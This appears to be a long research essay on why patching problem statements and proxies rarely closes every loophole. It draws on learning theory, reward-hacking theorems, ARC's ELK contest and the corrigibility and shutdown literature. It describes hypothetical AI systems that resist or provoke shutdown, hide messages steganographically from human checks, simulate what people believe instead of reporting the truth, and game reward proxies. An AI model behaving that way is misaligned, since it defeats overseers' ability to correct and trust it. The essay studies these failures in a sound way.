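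This affects finite automata, context-free grammars and formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which list alternative ways to qualify, such as "A and B, or C and not D", as eligibility rules often do. *Tight Bounds on Proper Equivalence Query Learning of DNF* (2011) gives an algorithm for learning DNF formulas and shows that it is optimal, with the number of queries growing roughly as 2 to the power √*n* for *n* features. The hardness proofs do not rely on unproved conjectures, but they require each proposal to have the same form as the target. In Angluin's hard cases, every target has a short description but the majority vote over all the targets does not, so a setter could converge quickly only by publishing a text that is too long to write.

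These results assume the worst case, in which an adversary always picks the least informative counterexample. Outside researchers have no reason to do that, but the nearest unblocked strategy tends to produce a literal solution that differs from the last one just enough to escape the patch, which is not very informative either.

Two changes to the rules make the task much easier. The first is to let the learner also ask about single cases it chooses. Finite automata can then be learned in polynomial time, although neither kind of question is enough alone. A setter can do the same by inventing borderline designs and deciding whether each would serve the purpose, instead of waiting for submissions.

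The other change is to accept an approximately correct statement. Angluin replaces each equivalence query with a batch of random test cases. To be 95% sure that the final statement is wrong on less than 1% of cases, the learner needs 369 random cases for the first check, and each later check needs about 70 more than the one before. The hard example with the single acceptable string becomes easy under this standard. But the guarantee covers only cases drawn in the same way as the tests. A solver who searches for whatever passes will find the remaining errors far more often than a random draw would.

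### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Computer scientists already run a loop of proposals and counterexamples to write software. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, analyse counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, usually shortened to CEGIS. It works like this:

1. A designer supplies a specification and a class of candidate programs, for instance a program with some blanks to fill in.
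2. A learner proposes a candidate that agrees with all the examples collected so far.
3. A verifier looks for a case in which the candidate violates the specification.
4. If the verifier finds one, it adds the case to the examples and the learner proposes another candidate. If it finds none, the learner keeps its candidate.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) gives the example of a program that must recognise whether a point with whole-number coordinates lies in a certain rectangle. The correct rectangle runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, and the candidates are all possible rectangles. The learner starts by accepting every point. If the verifier returns the counterexamples (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) in turn, those four are enough to find the boundary.

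They are enough because every candidate is a rectangle. Once the learner knows that (0, 0) is inside and (0, 2) is outside, it can exclude every point at height 2 or above, so one counterexample excludes infinitely many points. If the candidates were arbitrary sets of points, the same counterexample would exclude only that one point. How far a patch generalizes therefore depends on what the setter already knows about the form the purpose can take.

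In the patch loop, the problem statement takes the place of the candidate program, and a literal solution is a counterexample to it. The solver and the setter share the verifier's work, with the solver finding the case and the setter judging it. CEGIS has a formal specification to judge against, but the setter of an alignment problem has only the purpose, and the difficulty is writing that purpose down.

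If the class of candidates is finite, the loop must end. Every new counterexample eliminates at least one candidate, so with *N* candidates there can be at most *N* − 1 wrong proposals. Jha and Seshia relate how long the loop takes to the *teaching dimension* of the class, which is the number of examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the hardest target. This number can be as high as *N* − 1.

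An example of that extreme is a statement that has either no loophole or exactly one, hidden among a million designs. One counterexample would reveal the loophole, but showing by examples alone that there is none requires checking all million designs. A verifier that could certify a candidate statement as correct would make those checks unnecessary. Alignment has no such verifier, which is another reason why finding no new loopholes for a while after a patch is only weak evidence that none remain.

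For infinite classes, there is no general guarantee that the loop ends. Jha and Seshia ask whether the learner eventually settles on the right candidate, even if it never finds out that it has. They show that a verifier that always returns the smallest counterexample is no more powerful than one that returns any counterexample, because the learner can find the smallest one itself by testing smaller cases one at a time. A verifier that reports only counterexamples below some fixed size is strictly weaker.

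A family of candidates from their 2014 paper helps explain why. One candidate accepts everything, and each of the others accepts everything except one particular item. The learner cannot tell from good examples alone which candidate is right, because the exception may always be an item it has not seen yet. One counterexample settles the question. But if the exception is too large for the verifier to report, the learner again has only good examples, and no rule for guessing works in every case. Human reviewers have similar limits. They may miss a flaw that appears only in a very long proof or in systems much bigger than those they can test.

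### Which assumptions alignment may break

The guarantees for finite lists require the true reading to be on the list. That assumption is reasonable for a program with a few blanks, but alignment researchers disagree about what the problem is, and a setter may work out what they want only after seeing something they don't want. With the halving algorithm and a million readings, a twentieth counterexample at least proves that the true reading was never on the list or that the setter misjudged an earlier submission, but it doesn't show the setter what to add.

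The algorithm can't recover from a misjudgement. If the setter approves a literal solution, the loop ends with the wrong answer, and if the setter rejects a true solution, the correct reading is permanently eliminated. If a setter judges each submission correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 19 judgements right is only 38%. Learning theorists have methods that tolerate some errors by using more rounds, but these don't help with a kind of failure that the setter misses every time, such as the agent that keeps its operators content with steady good news.

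The solver's search space also has to stay fixed, because a statement that holds against current solvers may fail against later models. In the ten-dimensional example, a solver who can reach twice as far in every direction has 1,024 times as many cells to choose from.

The patch loop as written also leaves out the possibility that a patch creates new loopholes, as real rule changes can. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required part of each fleet to stay back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships from the front line. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower, and Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole used a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow the fleet down.

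The halving algorithm needs corrections both when the statement excludes a good submission and when it accepts a bad one. In the laboratory's example with three requirements, every correction came from a good submission that the statement had excluded. Perhaps the most serious gap is that a setter rarely learns of such errors, because solvers submit what the text allows. Someone with a fine design that breaks a badly worded clause will usually drop it or enter another contest without telling the setter.

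CEGIS has the same problem. In Jha and Seshia's model, the verifier returns only examples that a candidate wrongly accepts, so a candidate that accepts nothing would pass every check. Jha and Seshia therefore also give the learner a stream of good examples. The setter of an open alignment problem has few or no good examples, because a known one would be a solution. Without them, repeated patching can rule out every solution along with every loophole.

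Apple tasting, a branch of learning theory, deals with feedback of this kind. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), a learner classifies a sequence of items and sees the true label of an item only if it accepts it, just as someone sorting apples learns how an apple tastes only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also chooses the order of the items. Both analyze whether the number of mistakes grows more slowly than the number of items. This is a weaker goal than convergence, because a learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million items and 10,000 in a hundred million can meet it and still never stop making mistakes.

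An apple taster can accept a doubtful apple just to find out what it is like. A setter could similarly invite solvers to send rule-breaking designs that they believe still serve the purpose. Reviewing these designs takes time, but it is one of the few ways to discover that an earlier patch went too far.

### When nobody can game a proxy

So far each submission has been either acceptable or not. Many acceptance tests give a score instead, so we can ask whether repairs can produce a score that nobody can game. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) answers this precisely for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) from numerical rewards. The paper calls a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising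 the proxy score can never lower the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy rewards only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner ranks them the other way round. If the owner patches the proxy to reward the bedroom as well, it still leaves out the kitchen, but the proxy and the owner no longer rank any two of the eight possible choices of rooms in opposite orders, so one patch is enough.

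This success depends on the robot having only eight options. If it can also act at random, it can clean the attic half the time and do nothing otherwise. The patched proxy is then hackable again, because it scores this at 0.5 and a clean kitchen at 0, while the owner values them at 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two rewards' weights differ by more than a change of scale, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small changes are still possible in every direction.

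A useful unhackable proxy provably exists for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently. The proof starts from the true reward and adjusts it gradually until two policies tie, so it doesn't show how someone who can't write down the true reward would find such a proxy.

A setter should be careful about applying either theorem to a problem statement. A statement that accepts all true solutions and a million literal ones, all with the same score, counts as unhackable under the definition because it never ranks a literal solution above a true one. Yet a setter who takes the first submission that passes will probably get a literal one. In other respects the definition is too strict, as the authors acknowledge. It counts a proxy for washing dishes as hackable because the proxy would undervalue a robot that solved climate change instead, even though no robot will do that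 while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy may never cause reward hacking in practice. The authors cite experiments by other researchers in which optimizing a deliberately flawed proxy caused reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker standard. It assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward under some baseline policy, such as typical human driving, and counts an optimized policy as reward hacking only if it does worse than the baseline on the true reward. Repair can succeed under this definition, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that the best policy for a repaired reward never does worse than the reference policy. This is the most encouraging theorem here for someone who wants to fix a proxy as they go, but its standard is modest for an alignment problem,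 because an agent that does nothing might well meet it.

### What the proxy leaves out

Patches often add something the setter forgot to mention. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about *L* attributes of the world but can name only some of them in the proxy. Resources are limited, so a robot that keeps increasing the named attributes eventually has to take resources from the rest. If the process converges, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value.

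The paper illustrates this with a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, its best outcome gives them about 7.1 each and leaves nothing for diversity or well-being, so the total is 14.1. In the paper's simulations, the total rises at first, levels off and then drops below where it began, whichever two attributes the proxy includes, so a setter who checks only the early results would think the proxy works.

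The paper also gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or very bad, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Under those conditions, adding attributes one at a time doesn't solve the problem until the list is complete. If ten attributes matter and nine are on the list, the robot can still drive the tenth to its minimum.

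But the list doesn't have to be complete if the person can keep changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person look at the world at regular intervals and then give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. Without further assumptions this doesn't help, because the robot might do enormous damage between two checks for a tiny gain, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. They then assume that the robot reduces an omitted attribute only to improve a named one, and that the person always names the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the robot changes the world slowly enough between checks, every step is an improvement until the most valuable omitted attribute adds as much value per unit of resources as the least valuable named one.

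A stronger version reaches the best possible outcome without the person ever writing a complete description of what they want. In this version, the robot also holds every omitted attribute constant, and the person always names both the attributes that matter most and those that matter least, so that the robot trades one for the other.

Repeated repair converges in this case, but the conditions differ from those of the patch loop. The person sees the whole state of the world, including the attributes missing from the proxy, and knows how much each one currently matters. The robot moves in small steps and doesn't interfere with the person's ability to change its goal. A solver who works for a year and then submits a finished design gives the setter no chance to intervene along the way. Funding the work in short stages and revising the statement between them would come closer to the model, but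 the setter would still need a way to tell whether something the statement doesn't mention is getting worse.

### Can examples of patches teach the rest?

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could infer from a list of patches what its owner is trying to prevent, instead of obeying each patch separately. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids breaking white vases, but the robot then breaks a blue one and a red one, and the list grows until it includes black vases with cloisonné enamel. Armstrong pointed out that even the first patch requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in any place and any light.

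He wanted to know whether a rich enough set of example patches would let an AI infer most of the other patches people would want, including ones about very different things, such as not imprisoning small children. If so, the setter would need to write only enough patches for the solver to generalize from. In terms of the cube, each patch would forbid far more than the cell its wording describes.

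One commenter thought the example made the problem look harder than it is. A child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that blue ones are fine. Human solvers probably generalize similarly, so a setter could publish rejected solutions with the reasons for rejecting them. Another commenter suggested that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white ones. Someone replied that this works only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that they come from the button, and an AI that learns this has a reason to try to take control of the button.

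Armstrong worried that the AI would learn to manipulate people. More examples of the same kind would not remove that risk, because every patch in the list responds to a failure that somebody noticed. The rules "avoid failures" and "avoid failures that the setter will notice" therefore fit all of the examples equally well. To tell them apart, the setter needs at least one example of a failure that would normally have escaped notice, such as one planted on purpose or found much later by other means.

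## Case reports from alignment: the ELK contest and the shutdown problem

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the small theory non-profit where Eric Neyman works, wrote up the gap between avoiding failures and avoiding only the failures that people notice as a problem. A few weeks later, ARC offered outsiders prizes for progress on the problem.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that runs a building full of sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. Its *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage people like.

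Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A sequence that lets the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake looks as good on camera as one that stops the thief.

The predictor must represent the swap internally, or it could not predict the footage so well. The problem is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to use the predictor's internal information to answer simple questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. ARC calls this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

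The obvious method, training the reporter on cases that people understand completely, does not guarantee honest answers in harder cases, because two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* translates the predictor's information about what happened into human terms. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person would be right, but after a theft that fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there.

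### A game between a builder and a breaker

ARC studied the problem as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can argue that this world makes no sense. If that fails, the builder has to propose a different strategy.

Christiano and colleagues work through several rounds of proposal and counterexample themselves. In one, a person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then writes down what really happened. A reporter that imitates the watcher fails this test because its answers don't match the operator's labels when the watcher is fooled. But a reporter could instead imitate an ideal watcher who checks for every trick that a human operator might think of. It would match all the labels, yet still miss an attack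 that relied on physics no human understands.

The builder then gives the operator AI assistants that do research and explain the results. The breaker replies that training a neural network may discover some facts with far less computation than any process people can follow, so the predictor could still know more than the operator. Next, the builder looks for the model of the world that makes the best predictions and asks people to adopt it. In the worst case, that model has no part that corresponds to a diamond, so people could use it to label only the footage.

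To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the reporter understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the system knows better. The failure does not have to be likely. ARC wanted a method that would work however capable AI systems became, so one conceivable case was enough to reject a proposal. A rejected proposal could therefore still work well on every system anyone builds.

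In the report, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be much closer to solving ELK or understand much better what makes it difficult.

### What an entrant had to do

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the contest rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. An entry had to describe a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had published so far. ARC promised $5,000 for any entry that it thought met this standard. It offered $50,000 for an idea it had not considered, if the idea either looked promising enough or required another new idea to break.

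The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample that every later entry also had to address. In the patch loop, this amounts to patching the acceptance test while submissions are still coming in.

Entrants only had to find a strategy that ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat; they did not have to solve ELK. ARC warned that the rules were not fully precise and that it would award prizes at its own discretion. Entrants who were unsure what ARC wanted could ask questions, which ARC answered in public, or email rough outlines for comment.

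The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 in prizes. The contest had received 197 proposals by the end, and none won the $50,000 prize. The center's *ELK prize results* lists 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Fewer than twenty families of proposals covered about 90% of the entries, and ARC said it had underestimated the overlap. The earlier calculation with invented numbers treated submissions as independent. If most of the 197 entries repeat a few ideas, they cover far less of the space than 197 independent attempts would. ARC may have caused some of the overlap, because entrants had all read its long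 report, which suggested approaches.

### Hidden messages in the answers

One simple idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary. If two situations look identical on camera but the diamond is safe in only one of them, the human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers too. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the footage, and describe that one.

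Many entrants tried to repair this by rewarding useful answers. They proposed training a second AI to use the reporter's answers in some task, most often guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI did well. True answers should help the second AI much more than random ones would.

| What the training rewards | How a dishonest reporter can still score well | ARC's award |
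|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state | It describes a random situation that fits the footage | Honorable mention for the best entries |
| Answers that help another AI | It hides messages in the wording, or in its answers to questions that people cannot settle | Honorable mention |
| The same, but with little freedom in the wording and answers that must be consistent | It hides messages in its choice among whole situations that fit the footage | Prize |

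Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and ordinary language offers many ways to do it. If the reporter can phrase "yes" in 16 ways, its choice of phrase carries four bits of hidden information, and a thousand such answers carry 4,000 bits.

Limiting the reporter to a bare yes or no removes that channel, but another remains. Suppose a person can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, and tampering occurs in one case out of ten. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits on average, because it is usually no. A dishonest reporter that ignores the truth and uses yes and no as a code can send a full bit, so it would be more useful than the honest one. ARC thought that channels like these are essentially always available, so it gave only honorable mentions to entries that such channels could defeat.

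Better entries required the reporter's answers to be consistent with one another. If its answer about the thief has to agree with its answer about the door, a reporter can no longer make up each one separately. It can still encode a message, but only in its choice of a complete, consistent situation. ARC's simplest example uses the far side of the moon. Nothing in the vault depends on what happens there, so a reporter can describe it in whatever way encodes the message.

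Training could easily avoid questions about the moon. But when people suspect tampering, the footage doesn't settle many relevant facts, including whether tampering took place, and the reporter can use those facts in the same way. ARC was not sure that a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation. It counted the possibility as a substantive extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to these entries.

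The repairs made some progress, because each forced the breaker to assume something less certain. A reporter can hide messages in its phrasing using only ordinary language, but to hide them in a consistent story it needs an efficient code, which might not exist. Under ARC's rules, however, a counterexample counts until someone shows it is impossible, and nobody did.

Other families of proposals ended in a similar position. One entrant proposed to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. For example, a thief might put a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts almost identically, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty needs a measure of how much the world has changed, and the natural one is how much the predictor's internal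 state has changed. But if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a tiny internal change, such as inserting the word "not", can represent a large change in the world. ARC knew of no definition that avoided this problem.

The entries that compressed the predictor's state before the reporter saw it may have come closer. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that works out what a human would believe and encodes only that. The simplest version would list every possible world, and ARC acknowledged that such a compressor might not be feasible.

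### Who was optimizing what

In the hidden-message story, the training process does the searching, with the reward as its criterion. None of this means that the entrants found loopholes in ARC's wording. Entrants and ARC's staff imagined the failures, and nobody trained a reporter that behaved this way, so the failures are evidence about what is conceivable.

The entrants were searching for a proposal that would get past ARC's list. ARC designed the contest so that they could win without solving ELK, and one of its main purposes was to help newcomers understand the problem well enough to contribute. An entry that won $10,000 still met the contest's criteria even if a new counterexample later showed that it didn't solve ELK. The contest is evidence of how quickly alignment proposals run into counterexamples when experts look for them. It is much weaker evidence about whether researchers exploit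 a badly written problem, and ARC did not report any entrant trying to.

The judges had to fill some gaps in the acceptance test. Several entries penalised reporters for consulting too many parts of the predictor. ARC had already broken a related idea, and a counterexample with the same structure, though not technically the same one, worked against this one. The rules were ambiguous about whether that counted as a new counterexample. The judges rarely had to decide, because most of these entries had other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to break.

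ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it did not plan to correct. This discretion had drawbacks for entrants, but it also kept anyone from winning a prize just by rewording a defeated proposal so that the published counterexample no longer literally applied.

### From reporters to explanations

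The Alignment Research Center (ARC) eventually stopped adding counterexamples. Later in 2022 it published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The aim was to define precisely what it means to estimate something by assuming that its parts are independent unless there is a known reason they are not. By October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* described most of the approaches in the ELK report as alternatives that ARC was no longer pursuing.

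The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set out a more concrete target for the work. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent failures, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing it happen by testing the system on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ tries. Someone who understands the structure can estimate each chance separately, with about three million tries in total, and multiply the results.

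ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this kind of understanding is always available. ARC originally conjectured that every neural network has a short explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average output. The algorithm must be at least as accurate as random sampling and take no longer. It must also be "mechanistic", meaning roughly that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure.

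ARC itself found a solution that met the wording of this principle but not its intent, in which the explanation states the average and the algorithm reads it out. ARC repaired the principle by giving the network an additional, randomly chosen input and requiring the estimates to be good on average over the possible choices. With 100 binary digits of additional input, there are about 10³⁰ different averages to estimate, and an explanation as short as the network cannot list them all. This one change ruled out every explanation that works by storing answers, in whatever form, and ARC was willing to endorse the new wording.

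The word "mechanistic" was harder to deal with. Without it, the principle would be trivial, because random sampling itself would satisfy it. ARC has no formal definition of the word. Its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic to guide their own work, but an outside mathematician or an AI system does not share those opinions, so ARC looked for a formal proxy.

### A proxy that was too strict and too lax

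The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/*n* after *n* samples. The sum of these errors over all *n* grows without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. ARC conjectured that a mechanistic method could always do slightly better and keep the sum finite. If so, researchers could drop the word "mechanistic" and search for any method with a finite sum. AI systems are much better at that kind of search than at applying an informal concept.

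Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that this hope failed. They had found methods with a finite total for several kinds of problem. Just as ARC was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture, so the main conjecture is very likely false too. ARC has checked the counterexample in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

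Hilton and colleagues still had to study the counterexample until they were confident that it was a fundamental obstacle and didn't just exploit a loophole in the wording. If it had only exploited a loophole, they could have patched the conjecture and continued. Instead, they have mostly stopped this line of research.

The proxy was also too lax. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random samples with carefully spaced ones, often beat sampling in the same way, but they are not mechanistic. A solver could therefore have submitted one that satisfied the proxy's wording but not its intent. ARC still sometimes finds the proxy useful as a target for AI systems.

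Hilton and colleagues estimate that the conjecture took about a person-year of work. They now consider spending that effort a strategic mistake, mainly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving the problem for them. They see the result as a small setback for the matching sampling principle but a larger one for the hope of finding a simple formal proxy for it. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, which a precise statement was supposed to reduce.

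### Patching a counter

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also opened part of this work to outsiders in 2026, with a contest described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. Entrants had to estimate the average output of networks with random weights as accurately as possible within a limited amount of arithmetic. Software from the competition platform AIcrowd counted the arithmetic. Entrants could use any method and as much AI help as they liked. ARC warned from the start that the counter was "definitely hackable" and made entrants responsible for not hacking it.

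AIcrowd's *Phase 1 update* (2026) describes three loopholes that entrants used. The counter treated a 64-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so many entrants packed two small numbers into one large one and got two results from one counted operation. Copying data did not add to the count, so many built large tables in advance and looked up the results. Some ran ordinary random sampling outside the counter on 16 virtual processors, though the scoring assumed a single core.

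The organisers doubled the count for 64-bit arithmetic, began counting data movement and limited entrants' code to one core. A participant then calculated that work outside the counter still counted for about half as much as work inside it. The participant also measured that logical operations on packed bits were undercounted by a factor of 32. AIcrowd reproduced this result and allowed the technique, because the counter cannot distinguish a packed word from an ordinary whole number.

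For the second phase, the organisers stopped trying to assign a compute value to everything a program might do. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) requires all computation to go through the counter and lists the few other things a program may use. It also bans a list of evasions and any other mechanism with the same effect, and people review cases that automatic checks cannot resolve. These rules are close to Yudkowsky's advice to permit only what one has positively approved.

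A stricter counter did not fix another mismatch. ARC had expected the best methods to be mechanistic, but in the first phase they tended to be variations on sampling. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower, which favours the methods ARC hopes to learn from. ARC had also already set up a separate prize. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) offer $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second, awarded at ARC's discretion to the method that most improves understanding. As in 2022, human judges assessed the part of ARC's purpose that it could not write into a score.

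Work on repairing ELK proposals stalled, and ARC replaced the problem with one it could make more progress on, but which doesn't cover everything ELK did. *Competing with sampling* deals almost entirely with the difficulty of estimating rare catastrophes. It treats as separate the difficulty that a capable model may fool whatever checks its outputs, which is close to the original problem. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

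### Five requirements for a shutdown button

The request for an agent that never resists being switched off is a crude version of a problem that researchers have worked on for over a decade. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) set it out in *Corrigibility*, a paper named after the property of accepting correction. They consider an agent that maximises a score, and ask for a scoring rule that meets five requirements:

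1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any other agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as possible.

The list of requirements already closes some foreseen loopholes. The fifth rules out an agent that does nothing, and the third rules out one that provokes its operators into pressing the button.

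If an agent scores 10 for doing its job and 0 for shutting down, it will give up some of its score to keep people away from the shutdown button. If it scores 20 for shutting down, it will try to get someone to press the button. Stuart Armstrong developed *utility indifference* to balance the two scores exactly. When someone presses the button, the agent receives its score for shutting down plus a compensation that brings the total to what it would have expected without a press.

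Let *u* be the score the agent expects if nobody presses the button, given what it has done so far, and let *s* be its expected score for shutting down. After a press it receives *s* + (*u* − *s*) = *u* on average. If the chance of a press is *p*, its overall expectation is *pu* + (1 − *p*)*u* = *u*. This doesn't depend on *p*, so the agent gains nothing by changing *p*, and the first two requirements look safe.

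The fourth does not. Suppose the agent builds a helper, and making the helper obey the button lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. A disobedient helper would spoil the shutdown and lower *s*, but the compensation would rise by the same amount. The agent therefore expects a utility of 10 with a disobedient helper and 9.9 with an obedient one, so it builds the disobedient one.

The third requirement can fail too, because *u* depends on what can be inferred when the button isn't pressed. For example, a project might have a 50% chance of success and be worth 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If nobody ever presses the button, *u* is 5. If the agent arranges for its operators to press the button whenever the project fails, then no press means success and *u* is 10, so the agent has a reason to get itself switched off after bad news.

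One repair gives the agent, when the button is pressed, the utility it would have received in that same situation if something had blocked the press. A failed project then has no value whether or not anyone presses the button, so the incentive disappears. But the agent now plans as if nobody will ever stop it. Even if it is 99% certain to be shut down tomorrow, it will start a job that is useful only if it can finish next week. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined had been shown to meet all their requirements, and left the problem unsolved.

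### A version for decision theorists

The philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem for a new audience in *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists* (2024). In his version, the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause a press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. His version no longer lists requirements about other agents separately.

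Thornley started by proving three theorems rather than offering another scoring rule. They show that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed, even when doing so leaves them worse off. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice to do this. Theorems like these rule out a whole class of scoring rules at once, rather than one at a time as counterexamples do, and they show which conditions a solver could give up.

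He chose to give up the completeness condition, which requires an agent, given any two options, to prefer one or be exactly indifferent between them. He developed this proposal in an entry to the AI Alignment Awards, a prize contest that had the shutdown problem as one of its topics.

Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra dollar, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law will probably still be unable to rank them if one pays a dollar more. Thornley wants an agent that has preferences between futures in which it is switched off at the same time, but none between futures in which it is switched off at different times. A small advantage would upset a carefully balanced indifference between shutdown times, but it would not give this agent a preference.

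These invented numbers show how this might remove the motive to resist:

| | Agent does not resist | Agent resists, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if switched off early | 4 | 3 |
| Value if switched off late | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of being switched off early | 50% | 10% |
| Ordinary expected value | 7 | 8.4 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because the expected value of resisting is 8.4, compared with 7 for not resisting. Thornley's agent compares only futures of the same length. Resisting leaves it with 3 instead of 4 if it is switched off early, and 9 instead of 10 if it is switched off late. Since resisting is worse in both cases, the agent doesn't resist, however much longer it would last by doing so.

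Thornley, Alexander Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way to train such agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Each time an agent chose a given run length, the training reduced its reward for choosing that length again. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that had chosen a short run three times would receive 73% of the usual reward for another. The agents learned to collect coins effectively and to choose at random between long and short runs. This is a proof of concept on toy problems, and an advanced system might not generalise in the same way.

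### Objections and rival versions

Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences may not last. They picture an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members must all agree to any change. The members could often do better by agreeing in advance to each give way on some choices in return for others. Such bargains fill the gaps, so a capable agent might complete its own preferences and regain a reason to resist shutdown. Sami Petersen replied in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) with a choice rule that lets an agent keep the gaps without ending up with a plan that is worse by its own standards. The rule answers the objection that incomplete preferences must be irrational, but whether training would produce an agent that follows it is an empirical question.

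Thornley's argument also assumes that an agent must give something up to resist shutdown. If an agent can block the button without giving anything up, or blocks it as a side effect of doing its job, comparing futures of equal length gives it no reason to hold back. The agent that keeps its operators content with steady good news is an example. It doesn't need to want a longer life, because if cheerful reports raise its score on the office tasks, they do so for every run length, and the agent will keep producing them. Thornley's problem statement rules out trying to prevent a button press, but the laboratory wanted operators who would press the button when they should.

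Other researchers changed the requirements. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson (2024) propose giving a system the sole final goal of being shut down and making shutdown depend on useful work. Such a system has no reason to resist the button, but it may try to frighten or manipulate people into pressing it, which the third original requirement was meant to prevent. Goldstein and Robinson discuss this danger and consider it more manageable than the danger from an AI that wants to survive.

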